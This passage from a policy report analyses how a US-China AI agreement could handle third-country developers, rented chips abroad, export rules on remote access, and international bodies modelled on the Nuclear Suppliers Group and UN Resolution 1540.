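For customer checks, *L* is close to zero, because a government has good reason to require them even without an agreement. Washington could therefore accept Beijing's promise even if it doubted that Beijing would keep it. For a ban on training, *L* could be very large, since a government that cheated might go undetected for months and end up far ahead. If *L* were nine times *B*, each side would need to be more than 90% sure that the other would comply.

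The delay for open weights falls in between. If American developers waited and Chinese ones did not, the Americans could lose customers they would never win back. With *L* at twice *B*, Washington would need to be more than 67% sure that Beijing would comply. But publication is visible, so American developers could stop waiting as soon as a Chinese developer broke the rule. If that reduced *L* to a tenth of *B*, the required confidence would fall to about 9%. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that the clause should release each side from the delay as soon as the other side's developers break it.

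A promise to report stolen weights is harder to judge, because a government could break it for years without anyone finding out. It would still give an honest official in either government an argument for reporting a theft. But others would rely on the promise. A bank that assumed it would hear about every theft might put off fixing its security flaws, and would then be worse off than if there were no promise.

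## Developers and governments outside the agreement

Even if the United States and China fully complied with the agreement, a criminal could download a model from a French developer and run it on rented chips in Malaysia. Neither government could order the developer to delay publication, and both would have only indirect influence over the Malaysian cloud company. Developers outside the two countries are probably still well behind the frontier, but the chips needed to run models are already in other countries.

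### The nearest developers elsewhere

Mistral, the French company that makes Large 4, is probably the most likely developer in a third country to release a dangerous open-weight model. It is uncertain how far Mistral is from the frontier. AISI's July tests of cyber skills covered two Chinese open-weight models and none from Europe.

When Mistral published the weights of its previous large model, Large 3, in December 2025, it claimed only sixth place among open models on a popular leaderboard based on users' votes. Most of the models ahead of it were Chinese, and those were months behind the best closed American ones. Votes measure how much people like a model's answers, which is a poor guide to how well it can hack. Still, Mistral probably trails the Chinese developers, so a joint Chinese and American delay would gain some time. Nobody has shown that it would gain the five to eight months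 in the earlier worked example.

Companies in South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates also train their own large models. Any of them could catch up faster by adapting the published weights of Chinese models than by training from scratch.

The French developer Mistral already has to follow fairly demanding rules. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and publishing the weights does not exempt it. American federal law has no comparable requirements. European developers still largely set their own limits on acceptable risk, so common tests would be useful. The American and Chinese governments would do better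 to offer their tests to the EU than to pressure Mistral.

### Rented computers in third countries

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15%. Its data covered only a small part of the world's total, and the shares have probably changed as companies built data centres in South-East Asia and the Gulf. Even if only a tenth of the world's AI computing power is outside the two countries, that is far more than criminals need, since about 35 Nvidia H100 chips have enough memory to hold Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models.

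Suppose a gang rents 40 chips from a Malaysian cloud company and uses a Chinese open-weight model to attack a bank in Ohio. Beijing could control access to the model through its developer only until the developer published the weights. Washington could set conditions when the cloud company bought its chips, but it does not supervise each rental. The Malaysian government could make the company identify the gang and keep records, but an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not oblige it to. If the cloud company were a subsidiary of Amazon or Alibaba, Washington or Beijing could act through the parent.

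The US government has begun to regulate overseas data centres for a different reason. Its export controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in Malaysia. A Commerce Department rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to stop this. It took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

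The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of a chip's speed. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so

> chips needed to reach the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750

That matches the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. The rule also applies if the operator takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

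This rule will do little against criminals, because it depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much it rents. It does not cover a gang with a shell company in Panama. A gang in Guangdong could rent up to 750 chips, enough to hold 21 copies of Kimi K3. Running for 90 days at the realistic speed used earlier, those chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is roughly a tenth of Belfield's figure for training GPT-4 and more than enough to adapt a published model for crime.

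The same rule removed an export control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The Biden administration wrote that control in January 2025 for the most powerful closed models, but nobody enforced it. Washington still has other export powers, which it used against Fable in June. But it will find it harder to ask other governments to control weights after repealing the only American rule written for that purpose.

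The new customer checks could still be useful to a protocol. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. Washington could add a licence condition requiring the data centre to verify anyone who rents 16 or more chips and to preserve the records when police ask. That threshold is low enough to cover someone running a compressed copy of Kimi K3. Many honest start-ups also rent that many chips, so the check should require only proof of identity. Beijing is unlikely to endorse a rule aimed at its own companies, but it could put the same condition on Chinese cloud companies' foreign data centres and on buyers of Chinese chips.

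Either government would need local help to enforce this. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not enforce other countries' export controls. He said it can, however, arrange American checks and will act against companies that use Singapore to evade the controls. Sales records would not be enough for such checks. In 2025 Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, where customers used only 1% of the chips.

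Inspections also have limits. American officials inspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, in June 2025. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* reported that in November 2026 the company was again facing allegations, which it denied, that it had channelled Nvidia chips to China. An inspector can confirm that chips are in a building on the day of the visit, but needs customer records to find out who is using them remotely.

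### A club of suppliers

The two governments could invite other countries that supply models, chips or computing power to adopt the same conditions of sale. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for nuclear exports after India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. India had made the plutonium for the device in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty did not bind it.

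The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London in 1975, and their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group published common guidelines in 1978. A buyer of listed items had to promise not to use them for a nuclear explosive, accept international inspection, protect them from theft and pass the same conditions on to any later buyer. Each member applies the guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export law.

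France was the most important recruit. It did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, and in the mid-1970s its companies had agreed to sell plutonium separation plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Under American pressure, the Korean sale collapsed in 1976 and France withdrew from the Pakistani one in 1978. The group gave France a way to accept common limits without joining a treaty it disliked.

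The group's later record is mixed. Between 1978 and 1991, when it held no full meetings, Iraq bought equipment for a secret weapons programme. Much of that equipment had ordinary industrial uses and was not on the group's list. The members added a second list for such equipment in 1992. In 2008 they exempted India from one of their main conditions, largely because the United States wanted a nuclear deal with it. China, which joined in 2004, has since blocked India's own membership. The group now has 48 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a change.

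An AI club would also have difficulty including Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, because Beijing would not accept it as a fellow government. Taiwan could apply the club's rules without joining, as it already does with several international export control lists.

American chip controls against China are a less serious obstacle than they seem. During the Cold War, Western governments restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, while the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A similar group for AI could leave the chip dispute alone and deal only with customer checks, protection of model weights, and tests before publication. Its members could also tell one another which customers they had refused for hacking or weapons work, provided those customers could appeal.

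### A duty for every country

A suppliers' club does not bind countries that are not yet suppliers. In the early 2000s Abdul Qadeer Khan's network used a Malaysian factory to make centrifuge parts for Libya. Malaysia was not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had no law that covered such exports well. In October 2003 American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying the parts.

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 six months later. Besides the definition of a non-state actor that the protocol could borrow, it contains three main duties for every member of the UN:

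- to give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- to pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do so, or to help or finance others who do;
- to keep account of related materials, guard them, and control their export and passage across borders.

Fewer than half of countries reported on their progress by the October 2004 deadline, but about 185 of the UN's 193 members have since sent at least one report. The number of reports is a weak measure of enforcement, because a country can report a law that nobody applies. The committee that oversees the resolution can point out gaps and arrange help, but it cannot inspect or fine anyone. Poorer countries often lack the staff to write the laws, let alone enforce them.

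Malaysia's case suggests that such a duty can work, though slowly. The country passed a Strategic Trade Act in 2010, six years after the resolution, partly to comply with it. In July 2025 the government used that act to require permits for exporting American AI chips. The resolution wasn't written with AI chips in mind, but it had helped to create a law and an office that could deal with them.

A similar resolution on AI could oblige every country to punish AI-enabled attacks, make data centres identify large customers and preserve records for foreign police. It would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*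 (2026), does not mention AI. The dialogue could still cover AI help with nuclear weapons, which would be easier to agree on than AI help with hacking, since all three governments hack.

The UN General Assembly adopted a separate convention on cybercrime in December 2024. The convention requires its parties to outlaw unauthorised access to computers and to be able to order companies to preserve electronic records. More than 60 countries, including China but not the United States, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. Human rights groups object that it could help governments pursue critics abroad. An AI protocol could copy the rule on preserving records but apply it only to the acts the protocol names.

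### Existing groups and whom they leave out

Several international groups already work on AI, but none combines both countries, the main suppliers and binding rules.

| Group | Who is in it | Main gap | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety institutes | The United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and others | China | Common ways to test models |
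| Pax Silica | The United States and about 20 partners | China | Protection of chips and technology from theft |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | China and 28 other founders | The United States | Help for developing countries |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue on AI | Open to the whole UN membership | No power to bind anyone | Shared evidence and a hearing for small countries |

The safety institutes' network, launched in November 2024, is the most useful for writing tests. In an early exercise, institutes in several countries tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. The two governments would have the same problem when testing models against a shared threshold. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that the network excludes China. They think the US-China talks could gradually grow into a wider network of specialist officials,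 though they want that wider network to stay out of regulation.

Pax Silica, an American initiative from December 2025, is mainly about supply chains. Its official aim is to reduce "coercive dependencies", or reliance on suppliers that could use their position to apply pressure. By June 2026 it included India, Israel, Qatar and the EU, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, VOA reported. That could include stolen weights, but the signatories did not set rules for selling access to models. Chinese officials object to closed groups, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called this one "an exclusive small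 circle".

China's alternative now has 29 founding members. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that they signed in Shanghai on 16 July and include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. The organization's published aims are broad, to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and the report mentions no duty to test models or check customers. Indonesia's membership could be useful because Washington considers it a likely route for smuggled chips.

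Kazakhstan is in both WAICO and Pax Silica, so countries do not always have to choose between the two groups. Washington and Beijing could each present the same short list of minimum safety requirements to its own group without joining the other's. This would reach more countries than a new organisation could in its first years. But the two versions might diverge unless the same technical experts maintained both.

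In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on how to govern it. The United States opposed the appointment of the panel's 40 members in February 2026. Even without American support, the panel could publish evidence on which capabilities criminals are using. Governments outside the talks may trust that evidence more than a joint paper from two rivals.

### Rules that two powers wrote

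Countries outside the agreement have good reason to resent it. At the launch of WAICO, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Pakistan made a similar complaint about Security Council Resolution 1540, whose draft the permanent members had negotiated among themselves for months. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, argued that a body of 15 should not legislate for the world, though it still voted for the resolution.

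Export rules can burden countries that had no part in writing them. Singapore's signature on the San Francisco Declaration, an American security initiative, became public on 15 November. The next day Washington filed its chip rule, which requires licences for exports to Singapore because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". CNA quoted an adviser to AI companies who expected delays of months for new projects with Chinese links. The rule might reasonably lead Singapore to question the benefit of joining the initiative.

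One reply is that a minimum safety standard has to begin with the largest suppliers. If 190 countries adopted it but the United States and China did not, it would leave out nearly all frontier models. The Nuclear Suppliers Group started with seven governments for much the same reason. Negotiations among all UN members could also take longer than the few months' delay that a clause on open weights is meant to provide.

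That is a convincing argument about who should go first, but it does not entitle the first two to make all later decisions. They need nobody's permission to regulate their own companies. Once they make foreign buyers accept conditions, those buyers' governments should have a say. An accession clause could provide for this:

Any government may join by putting the safety floor into its own law and applying the agreed tests. It need not belong to any other group. Once it joins, it receives incident alerts and reports of software flaws on the same terms as the other parties, and takes part in decisions to change the floor.

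Alerts and flaw reports would give a country without AI companies a reason to join, since its banks and hospitals use much of the same software as those in other countries. But sharing them more widely makes leaks more likely, so until a repair is ready, new members should receive only a temporary defence against a flaw, as the United States and China would from each other.
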